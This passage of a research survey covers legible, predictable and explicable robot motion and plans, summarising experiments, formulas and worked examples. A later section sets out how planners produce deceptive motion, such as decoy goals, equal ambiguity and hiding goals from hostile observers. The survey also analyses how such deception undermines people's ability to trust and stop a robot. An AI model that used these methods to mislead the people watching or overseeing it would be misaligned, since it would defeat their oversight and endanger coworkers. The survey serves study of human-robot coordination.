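Another approach is to study how people move when they want someone else to understand their movements. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) filmed 14 people reaching for one of two bottles 5 centimeters apart. In one condition, the experimenter across the table pretended to work on a laptop. In the other, he watched, and the participants tried to make their choice clear through movement alone.

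Participants took longer when they were trying to communicate, 750 milliseconds on average instead of 650. Their hands also reached their widest opening earlier, after 59 percent of the movement instead of 71 percent. Some changed their grip, for instance by taking the farther bottle from the top. Participants seldom exaggerated their path, and did so mainly when one bottle partly blocked the other. In a pilot with five people, the two whose movements closely resembled the exaggerated robot motion were already familiar with the research.

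The camera could not show differences of a centimeter or two, so it may have missed small deviations like those of up to 1.6 centimeters found in an earlier study. Still, people did not make swings anything like those the robot planners produced.

Kebüde and colleagues then gave a simulated robot arm every combination of the four cues and had 30 people watch 96 videos each. Participants stopped each video when they were sure of the target. Their score was the share of the video that had played, or 1 if they guessed wrong, so lower was better.

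| Cues in the robot's movement | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Exaggeration only | 0.629 |
| Longer duration and changed grip | 0.460 |
| All four | 0.444 |

Guesses were worse with exaggeration alone and with every combination that included exaggeration but not a change of grip. Kebüde and colleagues suggest that this happened because participants saw the robot on a screen from a single angle, with poor depth perception, and because the robot always exaggerated in one direction. The benefit of a longer movement is less certain than it looks, because the score divides the time of the guess by the length of the video. People who take just as long to guess therefore get a better score when the video is longer.

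### How well the scores match people

Researchers have usually tested a new method for legible motion by comparing its best movement with one from an older method. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, instead made a set of movements by hand and checked how well ten legibility scores from six papers agreed with people's guesses about the movements.

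One test used films of a real robot arm making eight movements, each toward one of three objects. Each movement was shown in four clips, which stopped after 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of it. Each of 640 people online watched the four clips of one movement and guessed the target after each clip. Legibility was measured as the share who guessed correctly. Most scores had a correlation with this measure of around 0.5 in size, where 1 would mean that a score ranked the clips in the same order as people's guesses and 0 would mean no relation. Dragan and colleagues' score did about as well as the others.

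Some scores had negative correlations, meaning that they ranked the clips in roughly the opposite order. These scores penalized long paths. People guess better when they have seen more of a movement, but longer clips also show longer paths, so the penalty lowered the scores of the clips that people found easiest. Adding a term for efficiency can therefore cancel out the reward for legibility in the rest of the formula.

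In the other test, 102 people watched clips of a simulated arm from one of three angles. The arm made two different movements toward one of four cubes, and the clips stopped halfway. The viewing angle affected how often people guessed the cube correctly, but most of the scores, including Dragan and colleagues', don't account for it. Their score correlated negatively with people's guesses because the straighter movement scored as more legible, while people found the other one clearer. With only two movements, the sign of the correlation depends on a single ranking, so this test is better evidence that the viewpoint matters than that the score is wrong.

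Of the scores that did not require new guesses from people, the best overall was one from Bodden's work based on where the hand is heading at each moment. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that people pay attention to where the hand points, although a hand can point in one direction while moving in another. Wallkotter and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, so some scores might have done better with settings suited to these scenes.

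### Learning legible motion from data

Since then, researchers have increasingly used methods that learn legible motion instead of having a designer write the cost function. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) traces this change. With inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers the apparent goal of a behavior from examples. With reinforcement learning, it tries movements and adjusts itself to increase its reward.

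Others use diffusion models, which learn from examples to turn random noise into a movement step by step. The best known for legible motion is Legibility Diffuser, by Bronars and colleagues. According to *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026), it doesn't account for how ambiguous a scene is, and someone still has to set by hand how much it exaggerates.

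*Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a system with adjustable exaggeration. A setting of −1 produces the most ambiguous movement, 0 the predictable one and 1 the most legible. At 1, the system matched Legibility Diffuser on two computed legibility scores and completed its task every time. The scale is convenient for designers, but HERB's viewers show that observers will differ on which movement belongs at 0.

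The purpose of legible motion also changes when a person and a robot control an arm together, as when the person steers and the robot helps. The robot then has no goal of its own to reveal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* proposes that it instead reveal the goal it infers the person has. The robot indicates that goal by the direction it moves and its confidence by how much control it takes.

The newer methods have not replaced the original definitions. The planner in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses Dragan and colleagues' formula and observer model. Researchers also use computed scores to evaluate learned systems. *Through the Clutter* (2024) notes that Wallkotter's group trained a system on movements labeled by existing legibility measures and tested how accurately it scored movements instead of running a user study. Bronars and colleagues compared their system with other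 planners by score, using a scene with two evenly spaced objects. How well a system trained and tested on such scores works with people is limited by how well the scores match people's guesses, and Wallkotter and colleagues found that most scores agree with those guesses only moderately.

A method by Busch avoids this problem by using people's guesses as the reward. In Wallkotter and colleagues' comparison, it agreed with people by far the most, as expected of a score computed from their guesses. But someone has to watch each movement it evaluates and make a guess, so Wallkotter and colleagues recommend it only for robots that can learn from their partners as they work together.

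## Legible, predictable and explicable plans

When a robot arm reaches for a bottle, a person watching only has to infer its goal. A robot that lays a table makes many reaches, so the person may also want to know which dish it will fetch next. A planner is a program that chooses a sequence of actions like this, usually the most efficient one that reaches the goal.

Researchers have used overlapping and sometimes conflicting terms for plans that people can interpret. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018), in *Explicability?*, sort them out with these definitions:

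- Explicability is how close a plan comes to what the observer expects, given a known goal.
- Plan predictability is how far the steps seen so far narrow down the remaining steps, given a known goal.
- Plan legibility is how far the steps seen so far narrow down the possible goals.

The word "predictable" means something different for plans than for arm movements. An arm movement is predictable if an observer expects it once she knows the goal. A plan that matches her expectations in this way is called explicable. A plan is predictable if she can infer its remaining steps from the first ones, even if the first ones surprised her.

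### One errand, three plans

Suppose a kitchen robot has to set a place for one person with a plate, a bowl, a mug and a glass from the dishwasher, carrying one item at a time. The dining table and the cupboard stand side by side at the other end of the room, so someone who doesn't know the robot's task may think it is putting the dishes away. The table below compares three ways the robot could begin.

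| What the robot does first | Would someone who knows the errand expect it? | Errands that still fit | Possible orders for the remaining dishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the plate straight across the room | Yes | 2 | 6 |
| Carries the plate in a wide curve, away from the cupboard | No | 1 | 6 |
| Stacks all four dishes on the floor, plate at the bottom | No | 2 | 1 |

The straight trip is explicable, but it doesn't reveal the errand or the order of the dishes. The wide curve is only legible, because it rules out the cupboard but looks wasteful to anyone who knows the errand. The pile on the floor is only predictable. Nobody would have expected it, but someone who knows the errand can now see that the robot will work down from the glass to the plate.

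These judgments can change as the plan unfolds. If the robot starts a cleaning cycle in the empty dishwasher, the pile begins to make sense to the observer. Before the robot has moved, a predictable plan must also be explicable, because the observer can rely only on her expectations. Legibility matters least at the end, when she can usually infer the goal from the result.

### Learning what people expect

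When roboticists plan an arm movement, they can often assume that people expect a short path, although some of HERB's viewers did not. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that it is harder to say what people expect of a whole task. *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* (Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to darken a bright room. It can close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs. Breaking the bulbs may be easiest for a robot that has trouble moving around, but people who don't know this will expect one of the other two.

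Zhang and colleagues want the robot to choose the plan that minimizes

cost(plan) + α × distance(plan, expected plan)

where α sets how much weight the person's expectations get. The robot knows its own costs but not the plan that the person expects. The researchers therefore estimate the distance from the way people label actions.

1. A person watches a plan one action at a time and names the task that each action seems to serve, such as "collect" or "store". She leaves the label blank if the action makes no sense to her. She also names the task she expects next.
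2. A statistical model learns from these examples to predict the labels that people would give to new plans.
3. The explicability score is the share of actions that have a label. The predictability score is roughly the share of actions at which the person correctly names the next task.
4. The planner uses the predicted scores, along with cost, to guide its search.

In one example, a rover has to put a resource into storage and observe two locations. It picks up a resource and then moves away from the storage area. The observer is surprised but can still label the move "observe", because it brings the rover closer to a location it has to observe. When the rover then turns back, she sees no reason for it and leaves that move unlabeled.

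Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation, with fixed rules in place of a human labeler. They report that the more interpretable plans raised plan cost by about 10 percent, but in the six trials for which they give plan lengths, the average rose by 6.5 percent, from 23.1 steps to 24.6.

They then had 13 people judge videos of a robot building towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy, which the robot could tell from markers but the people could not see. The robot's planner treated heavy blocks as harder to lift, so its optimal plan sometimes took more steps than seemed necessary. In one case, the robot left a heavy block in place and moved two light ones on top of it. For each of eight problems, every participant labeled both the optimal plan and the plan produced with the learned model. Participants found a purpose for 77.8 percent of the actions in the optimal plans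 and 97.3 percent in the others. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the optimal plans 6.92 on average for comprehensibility and the others 9.65 (p < .001). The researchers used only problems in which the optimal plan was likely to look odd, so the gap would be smaller across ordinary tasks.

Chakraborti and colleagues, four of whom had worked on this study, later pointed out that people can name the purpose of an action without having expected it. A worker who sees a robot push a block with its elbow can tell that it is building a tower and still be surprised. People who label plans may also report what they want rather than what they expect. Someone who objects to a robot vacuuming at night may find it unexpected or may not want it. A model trained on many people's labels may not fit any one person well.

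### Plans that can be completed from their first steps

Even a plan that fits someone's expectations can leave her guessing if she expects several plans equally. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, designed plans for a partner who knows the goal and has seen the first few steps. The *t*-predictability of a plan is the probability that she correctly infers all the remaining steps after seeing the first *t*:

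P<sub>t</sub>(plan) = exp(−β × cost of the remaining steps) / Σ exp(−β × cost of each possible way to finish)

The constant β describes how strongly the observer expects the robot to act efficiently. When β is zero, she considers every way to finish the plan equally likely, and as β grows she comes to expect only the most efficient. A planner for legible motion has to reveal a goal fixed in advance, but a *t*-predictable planner can also choose how the plan ends, so it looks for an ending that is easy to convey and a beginning that conveys it.

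Suppose a delivery robot has to visit four rooms, Near, West, East and Far, in any order. It is 7 meters from Near and 20 meters from both West and East. Near is 15 meters from West and East and 25 from Far. West and East are 24 meters apart, and each is 20 meters from Far.

The shortest route runs Near, West, Far, East and is 62 meters long. Its mirror image, Near, East, Far, West, is just as short, so someone who sees the robot go to Near can't tell which way it will turn next. With β = 1, she gives each of these two routes a probability of 49 percent. If the robot goes to West first, the shortest way to finish is Near, East, Far, at 50 meters. The next shortest is 55 meters, so she gives the shortest a probability of 99 percent.

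| Route | Length | Probability that the observer infers the rest: before the robot moves | After one stop | After two stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near, West, Far, East | 62 m | 49% | 49% | 98% |
| West, Near, East, Far | 70 m | 0.02% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The route that starts at West is 13 percent longer than the shortest route, and the observer would have given it a probability of about 1 in 6,000 beforehand. It is worth taking if she has to act after the first stop, such as to unlock the last room in time. If she can wait until the second stop, the longer route gives her almost no benefit. The result also depends on how efficient she expects the robot to be. With β = 0.2, her probabilities after the first stop are 33 percent on the shortest route and 58 percent on the longer one.

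*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a simpler score that is higher when there are fewer possible ways to finish. In this example, the three rooms left after the first stop can be visited in six orders on either route, so counting the orders cannot distinguish the routes unless the inefficient ones are left out.

The formula also assumes that the observer has a single, correct model of the agent and never revises it, however strangely the agent behaves. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) derives the formula as a special case under these assumptions. A real observer who sees the robot pass up Near for West might think that somebody has already dealt with Near.

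The calculation grows quickly with the number of rooms, since ten rooms can be visited in 3.6 million orders, so Fisac and colleagues add up only the most efficient ways to finish. In 270 random layouts, this shortcut gave the same plan as the full calculation 242 times for *t* = 1 and 263 times for *t* = 2.

They tested the plans online with 200 people, after excluding 42 who failed attention checks. Participants watched three robots that each had to visit five or six targets. One robot took the shortest route, one planned for an observer who had seen one stop, and one planned for an observer who had seen two. Each participant saw the same number of stops in every trial, either none, one or two, and then clicked on the remaining targets in the order they expected the robot to visit them. The model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.87 with people's success.

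People who had seen none of the robot's stops predicted the shortest route best, and those who had seen one stop did best when the robot had planned its route for people who had seen one. After two stops, people predicted both specially planned routes better than the shortest one, but the two did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers picked the 15 layouts in which the method had the most to gain in theory, so the benefit would be smaller in randomly chosen layouts.

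A robot that was easy to predict at one moment was not necessarily well liked overall. The robot that planned for two stops was no more popular than the one that planned for one, even among people who had seen two stops, because its first two moves confused some of them. One participant who had seen fewer stops wrote about the robot that planned for two, "I want to beat this robot against a wall." Fisac and colleagues suggest that a weighted combination of different values of *t* would work best, but they did not test one.

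In a second study, 14 people worked with a real robot that visited five targets projected on the floor. From the third target on, sensors would catch the robot unless the participant had already jammed them by steering a small remote-controlled robot into each one. Participants therefore had to infer the order of the last three targets while the robot was still on its way. They completed four trials with the shortest route and four with a plan designed for an observer who has seen one stop. They succeeded significantly more often with that plan (p < .001), and 12 of the 14 preferred it. This is better evidence that the plans help people coordinate than the online clicks are, although it comes from a small group and four layouts.

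### Planning with the observer's beliefs

Fisac's planner is designed for one property. In *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, Miura and Zilberstein build the observer into the planning problem so that one method can produce several properties. They start from the Markov decision process, a standard model for planning when actions have uncertain results. It specifies the possible situations, the available actions, the probability of each result and the reward for each action. In their version, the reward also depends on what the observer believes.

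1. The observer starts with a probability for each possibility that matters, such as each goal the agent might have.
2. After each action, the planner computes how she would revise these probabilities by Bayes' rule if she assumes that agents usually choose good actions.
3. For legible behavior, the reward is higher the closer her beliefs are to the truth. For explicable behavior, the planner subtracts the probability she gives to an agent that acts at random, an idea that comes from *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020).
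4. The planner searches for the behavior with the highest total reward.

In one example, a robot has to stack blocks to spell ARMS, and the observer thinks it might be spelling RAMS. The most efficient first move is to take the S off the stack, which suits both words. The legible plan first puts the R on the A, after which RAMS would take more effort to finish than ARMS. In another example, a car brakes early for a crosswalk to show a pedestrian that it will stop. Plans can also combine the properties. In a maze, an agent that plans only for legibility makes a detour to show which exit it is heading for, and one that also avoids looking random makes a smaller detour.

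Such planning takes a lot of computation. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best action depends only on the current situation. Here it also depends on what the observer has concluded from the history she has seen, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. An agent with two choices at each step has about a million possible histories after 20 steps. Miura and Zilberstein prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. No known method solves all such problems quickly. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (2018) proves that when observers see only part of the behavior, even deciding whether a suitable plan exists can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

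These results concern the worst case. In Miura and Zilberstein's experiments, an exact method failed to solve a maze and a crosswalk problem within 60 minutes and 2 gigabytes of memory. A sampling method, which simulates many possible futures, did better than the ordinary plan in every problem except one where the ordinary plan was already the best. The experiments measured only a simulated observer's beliefs, and Miura and Zilberstein left tests with people to later work. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) gives approximate methods with performance guarantees.

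Their model assumes that the observer sees everything and takes no action. *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning under Partial Observability* (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025) drops the first assumption. In one of its grid problems, the observer cannot see some cells and receives unreliable observations, so the agent takes a longer path on which she can see it better. The method also handles goals that change along the way. But the agent has to know what the observer has seen, and a robot can't know this if it can't tell, for example, whether a nurse is looking up from her notes.

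Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, aim to avoid writing a special planner for each kind of legible behavior. For each goal that the observer might consider, an ordinary planner finds the lowest-cost plan and the lowest-cost plan that includes the steps seen so far. The first cost divided by the second measures how well those steps fit the goal. If the lowest-cost plan has 10 steps and the one that includes the observed steps has 12, the ratio is 0.83. For plans of 100 and 102 steps, it is 0.98. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula uses the difference between the costs, so it would treat the two detours the same.

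Persiani and Hellström also want the robot to calculate these costs as the observer would, so it needs a model of the observer's model of the robot. They found that more legible plans are generally less efficient, that legibility can be increased only a little in some kinds of task, and that the planner needs an extra term to balance legibility and efficiency. The latest work they discuss is from 2020, so the method may be older than its date suggests.

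### Conforming or explaining

A robot whose best plan looks odd to a person can change the plan or what the person knows. The tower-building robot could lift the heavy block, as the person expects, or it could tell her that the block is heavy. Chakraborti and colleagues call the second option model reconciliation. The robot explains differences between its model and hers until she agrees that its plan was the best one.

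Conforming to the observer's expectations takes extra effort every time, while an explanation may have to be given only once. Suppose that moving the heavy block takes 20 extra seconds per tower and an explanation takes a minute. Explaining then saves time from the fourth tower on, if the same person is watching and remembers the explanation. If a different person watches each time, conforming is faster.

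The two options also require different knowledge. To conform, a robot only needs to know what people expect, which Zhang and colleagues' labels can show. Explaining requires knowing why they expect it, and a blank label does not reveal which of their beliefs is wrong. If the robot cannot carry out the plan that the person expects, it can only explain.

Miura and Zilberstein's *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* presents a model for planning actions and messages together to influence an observer's beliefs. Some actions also serve as explanations, as when a robot sets a heavy block on a scale in front of a worker. Chakraborti and colleagues note that an observer cannot predict such an action, but that it can make the whole plan explicable.

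Explanations help less with predictability. After the robot has gone to Near, someone who knows every distance in the four-room example still can't tell whether it will turn west or east. Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that people will need explicable behavior less as they get used to a robot's quirks, but expect legible and predictable behavior to remain useful even when the person's model of the robot is entirely correct.

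## Observers who differ, learn or are deceived

If no single cost function suits every observer, a robot might keep its own and let people learn it, since its quirks matter less once people are used to them. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) tested how far this goes in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, using HERB, the two-armed robot whose reach five people had imagined in five different ways.

### Learning how a robot moves

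Dragan and Srinivasa had 25 people online watch the robot HERB reach for a bottle in 13 positions on a table, with instructions to learn how the arm moves. Before and after training, participants took a six-scene test. For each scene, they imagined the reach, watched three movements and picked the one that matched what they had expected. Only one was HERB's real movement, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. Accuracy rose from 62 to 77 percent.

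Accuracy reached 84 percent for bottle positions shown in the training videos but did not improve for two positions the videos left out. The difference between the kinds of scene was not statistically significant, so this is only a hint that the training did not carry over to new positions. Participants seemed unaware of this possible limit and rated their confidence in predicting HERB at 5.76 out of 7 on average.

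Dragan and Srinivasa then made the robot's movement less natural by changing the cost function so that the arm moved its wrist less and its shoulder more, the opposite of how people reach. Another 24 people went through the same training, and their accuracy rose only from 34 to 48 percent. In scenes where the more natural movement was one of the choices, 48 percent still picked it after the training, and 43 percent picked the robot's actual movement. Groups that watched 21 or 29 videos did no better than the group that watched 13. The group that watched 29 did worst, although Dragan and Srinivasa say this may be due to chance.

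HERB always moves the same way in the same scene, so in principle an observer could learn its movements completely. Any surprise comes from errors in her own model, as it did for the pilots whose flight computer deleted their altitude limits. But the arm has seven joints, and people had to infer a general rule from a few examples. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) interprets the training partly as repetition and argues that learners also need contrast, such as examples of how the robot does not move. That would explain why more videos of the same kind did not help. Participants saw wrong movements in the tests, but nobody told them which ones were wrong.

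In a third experiment, 16 people stood beside the real HERB, as close as they could while still feeling sure that the arm would not hit them. After watching the training videos, they stood an average of 7.35 inches closer. Their average distance was then almost exactly the safe distance for that reach, but eight of the 16 stood too close. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it keeps people from trusting the robot too much. The evidence for this is thin, since the increase in people standing too close fell just short of statistical significance (p = .059). The experiment does show why a good average forecast is not enough when people who err in one direction could be hit by the arm.

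### Where the observer stands

Practice does not help an observer who cannot see the difference between two movements. Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility formula assumes that the observer knows the robot arm's exact position at every moment. *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2016) takes the observer's viewpoint into account. Its planner projects the movement and the possible goals onto the observer's two-dimensional view, then applies the formula to costs measured in that view.

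The earlier worked example shows how much this matters. The robot's hand starts at (0,0), two objects stand at (−1,4) and (1,4), and the robot is going to pick up the one on the right. Suppose one person looks straight down at the tabletop, and two others sit to its left and right and look from 30 degrees above it. The right-hand object is farther from the person on the left, so it appears higher than the other object to that person and lower to the person on the right. The table gives the probability each person would assign to the right-hand object being the target when the hand is halfway there. The raised path lifts the hand by one unit in the middle and is about as long as the bent one.

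| Path | Seen from above | Seen from the left | Seen from the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 61% | 53% | 53% |
| Bent outward | 76% | 58% | 58% |
| Raised | 61% | 62% | 43% |

The raised path is the best of the three for the person on the left, makes no difference to the person looking down, and misleads the person on the right, who sees the hand rise toward the wrong object. The bent path helps everyone, but the people at the sides get only a third of the benefit.

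Nikolaidis and colleagues' planner also lifts the arm for an observer at the side. They tested such movements online with a simulated arm and two viewpoints. People guessed the target correctly 44 percent of the time when the planner had allowed for their viewpoint, and 20 percent when it had assumed an all-seeing observer. If they were choosing between two objects, as the paper's illustrations suggest, both rates were below chance, and the movement planned for an all-seeing observer led most people to the wrong object. The researchers suggest that the robot may also have to move its head and torso to make its target clear from some angles.

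Even a movement planned for the right viewpoint can give conflicting signals about its goal. In another test, a moving point rose to show that it was heading for the farther goal, then had to come down to reach it. Observers' confidence dropped during the descent, and several wrote that the point seemed to be changing goals.

Something may also block the observer's view. Exaggerated motion doesn't help while the robot is out of sight, so the planner moves it straight through hidden stretches and makes the detour only where the observer can see it. In a test with 94 people, part of the scene was covered except for a small window. A path through the window was significantly more legible than one that swung out to the side and missed it (p = .010).

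In tests of pointing gestures, *Legible Robot Pointing* found that planning for legibility never made a gesture less clear, but how much it helped depended on where the observer was. *Legibot* (2024), a planner for service robots, encourages the robot to stay within the observer's field of view. It also addresses accidental signals, such as when a robot passes an obstacle on the right and so lines up with a goal it is not heading for.

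### Several watchers at once

A robot crossing a busy restaurant has many observers, and some robots should hide their goals from certain observers. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* assigns each observer a region that she can see and a weight between −1, for a hostile observer, and 1, for a friendly one. The planner looks for a path that is legible to friendly observers and illegible to hostile ones, where illegibility is 1 minus legibility.

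When a path could avoid the hostile observer's region, the planner could reveal its goal to the friendly observer and hide it from the hostile one. The friendly observer's legibility score rose from 0.438 on the straight path to 0.540, and the hostile observer saw nothing. When the hostile observer could see everything the friendly one saw, the planner had to compromise. In one such scene, the path hid the goal from both about equally, lowering the friendly observer's score from 0.431 to 0.390 and the hostile observer's from 0.442 to 0.400. These scores were computed without human participants, using the same observer model that fits people only moderately well.

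Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, look for plans that serve both purposes at once. In their example, two factories have two packages each, and a truck has to deliver two of the four, which gives six possible pairs. A friendly observer can tell which factory a package came from, while an adversary cannot tell the packages apart.

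If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friendly observer has four possible pairs to consider. If it takes both from A, she knows which two it has. The adversary has six possibilities either way. Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by how many more goals remain possible for the adversary than for the friendly observer, divided by the largest possible difference. The mixed load scores (6 − 4)/5, or 0.4, and the load from A scores (6 − 1)/5, or 1.

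The plan works because the two observers have different information and the truck's planner knows what each of them can detect. If both had the same sensors, anything that informed one would inform the other. Even with different sensors, the agent may have to be less clear to its friends to keep its enemies uncertain of its goal. In three of the harder test problems, with simulated observers, the average score was between 0.24 and 0.36. Plans that aimed only to reveal the goal or only to hide it scored lower.

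### Hiding a goal with the same mathematics

A planner that can calculate which movements reveal a goal can also calculate which ones conceal it. In *An Analysis of Deceptive Robot Motion* (2014), Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa began with how people would deceive, built a mathematical model that lets a robot plan deceptive movements, and then studied how these movements affect people's interactions with the robot. A longer version, *Deceptive Robot Motion* (2015), adds work on repeated deception and describes deception as "communicating false information, or hiding information altogether".

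In the model, a robot can deceive an observer about its goal in three ways. It can maximize the legibility of a decoy goal, keep all the goals equally probable, or keep switching the goal that it appears to be heading for. In the worked example, a hand reaching for the right-hand object can first swing out to the left through (−1.5, 2). Halfway along, the observer gives the left-hand object a probability of 76 percent, but this path is 38 percent longer than the straight one. If the hand instead moves straight up the middle to (0, 2) before it turns, the observer stays at 50 percent, and the path is only 3 percent longer than the straight one.

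The two kinds of deception also cause different harm. Suppose the observer is clearing the table with the robot and reaches for the other object once she is 70 percent sure which one the robot will take. If the hand moves up the middle, she waits and loses time, but if it swings left, she reaches for the right-hand object just as the arm turns toward it.

Concealment can have a good purpose. Dragan and colleagues mention that games against a robot are more engaging if the robot can bluff. *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* gives the example of an eavesdropper who works out a password from the timing of someone's keystrokes. It uses variants of one algorithm to find behavior that reveals a goal, by leaving at most a certain number of goals possible, or hides it, by leaving at least a certain number. A robot that assembles chairs and tables can reveal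 that it is making a chair by starting with the seat, or keep an observer guessing by starting with the legs.

Deception needs an observer model just as much as legibility does, and a wrong model can undermine either. *Acting Deceptively* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011) describes an algorithm that a robot uses to decide whether a social situation warrants deception and to choose a deceptive action based on a model of the individual it is trying to deceive. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* notes that an observer who sees the same trick repeatedly may learn to recognize it. The robot would then have to vary its decoys.

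### Whether legible behavior deserves trust

Dragan reports in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that people trusted a legible robot more when they worked with it. One could argue that this trust was justified, because a legible robot lets an observer learn its goal early, so she can plan around it and step in if she objects.

This argument depends on the apparent goal being the real one. So does the legibility score, which averages the probability that the observer gives to the robot's actual goal. But she cannot calculate the score while the arm is moving, since she doesn't yet know the goal. She sees only a movement that strongly suggests one object, and like any other form of communication, it can be false. A hand that passes through (1.5,2) looks the same to her whether it is going to the right-hand object or is about to turn back to the left.

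How far she should rely on the movement therefore depends on how often such movements have been honest. An outward bend raised the probability of the right-hand object to 76 percent for an observer who assumes the robot never bluffs. If the robot makes the same bend on one reach in ten when it is going for the other object, the probability falls to 71 percent, and an observer who needs to be 70 percent sure can still act. If it bluffs on one reach in eight, the probability is 69 percent and she has to wait, so a small amount of deception can remove the practical value of honest signals.

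Legible behavior is in one way better grounds for trust than ambiguous behavior, because people can check it. If a robot signals a goal early, an observer can see whether it then goes there. After a few hundred reaches, a coworker has good evidence of how reliable that robot's signals are. The evidence is weaker if she seldom sees how the robot's actions end, or if the robot has more to gain from bluffing on some occasions than on those she has watched.

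She should also distinguish deception from mistakes. Wallkotter and colleagues point out that a robot's movement can obscure its intentions deliberately or incidentally. To the person on the right of the table, the raised hand seemed to head for the wrong object because the planner had chosen the movement to suit her neighbor's viewpoint. A better observer model would fix that mistake, but it would make a deceptive robot more effective.

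Even an honest signal shows only what a robot is going to do, not whether it should do it. For example, a hospital robot may signal clearly that it is about to deliver one patient's medicine to another. A nurse who sees the signal has good reason both to believe it and to stop the robot.

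## Experiments on coordination and trust

To stop a hospital robot, a nurse has to read its signal in time and decide how far to rely on it. Experiments on readable behavior usually measure only part of this. Some record how soon people guess a robot's goal from a video, and others record how quickly or how well a person and a machine finish a job together. A gain on one of these measures does not guarantee a gain on the other, nor does an increase in stated trust guarantee an increase in actual reliance.

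### Filling tea orders with a robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether legible motion helps people who work beside a real robot. Eighteen people from the local community, five of them with a technical background, filled tea orders with a two-armed robot. For each order, the robot reached for one of four colored cups. The participant had to work out which cup it was reaching for and gather ingredients from the bins of the same color. The robot and the participant then put their items on a tray.

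The researchers designed the task so that the third of the four orders would be the main test. Participants knew that the robot would take the two front cups before the two back cups, so they did not have to guess the second and fourth orders. The front cups stood far enough apart that a direct reach revealed the first order early. The third order was harder to predict because the back cups were closer together and farther from the robot.

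Each participant did the task three times. The robot moved predictably in one round, legibly in another, and functionally in the remaining one, and the researchers varied the order from person to person. Functional motion only has to reach the cup without hitting anything, and may twist and turn on the way.

The planner for functional motion can produce many different paths because it samples positions at random. Dragan and colleagues generated a few and used the one with the lowest legibility score, so their functional motion was a bad case rather than a typical one.

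Coordination time ran from the moment the robot started moving until the participant named the right cup aloud or reached for the right ingredients. Legible motion cut this time by 33 percent compared with predictable motion (p = .01), and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. Participants took much longer with functional motion than with predictable motion (p < .0001). The type of motion accounted for 67 percent of the variation in coordination time, although much of that came from the long times with functional motion. In the first order, where the goal was obvious, legible and predictable motion did equally well.

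One man noticed that the cups came in the same sequence every time, so he could predict the robot's next cup without reading its movement. In his last round, which used functional motion, he needed almost no time to name the cup.

The time to complete the whole order did not differ significantly between legible and predictable motion (p = .27). Participants took slightly longer to gather the ingredients when the motion was legible, because some of them looked back at the robot to check their guess. Still, 15 of the 18 finished sooner with legible motion. If the type of motion made no difference, 15 or more would do so only about four times in 1,000. The published statistics match an analysis that treats the 54 measurements as coming from 54 different people, which makes small but consistent differences hard to detect. Legible motion therefore probably saved some time overall, though less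 than it would have without the double-checking.

Participants also rated functional motion significantly lower than the other two on every scale, including trust, which the researchers measured with statements such as "The robot was trustworthy." Legible motion tended to get higher ratings than predictable motion, but none of the differences was significant. The ratings left little room for improvement. Asked whether it was easy to predict what the robot was reaching for, participants gave predictable motion an average of 6 out of 7 and legible motion 6.61. When participants had to choose which version they were fastest with, found easiest and preferred, legible motion did beat predictable motion (p < .01), and 12 of the 18 preferred it.

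Dragan's claim that people trust a legible robot more holds in this experiment only when legible motion is compared with functional motion. With 18 participants, a modest difference in trust between legible and predictable motion could have gone undetected.

Participants also tended to say that the legible motion matched their expectations better than the predictable motion did. Their ratings of the two properties had a correlation of 0.91. Some called the predictable reach inefficient or said, incorrectly, that it had first headed for the wrong cup. Dragan and colleagues suspected that people come to believe they expected whichever motion is easier to work with. To test this, they ran an online study in which 16 people with no goal to infer imagined the reach they expected, watched both movements and chose the predictable one about 70 percent of the time (p = .025). A questionnaire that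 people fill in after working with a robot may therefore not show which property helped them.

### From early guesses to joint work

The gain in coordination time is large compared with the gain in the 432-person video study. In the videos that Kebüde and colleagues used, exaggeration alone even made guesses worse.

Many studies only ask people to guess a robot's goal and do not measure coordination or trust. For *Legibot*, 132 people online watched clips of a service robot and said which person it was approaching. *Through the Clutter* suggests, without measuring it, that people who cannot reliably guess what a robot is reaching for will feel less comfortable working with it and trust it less.

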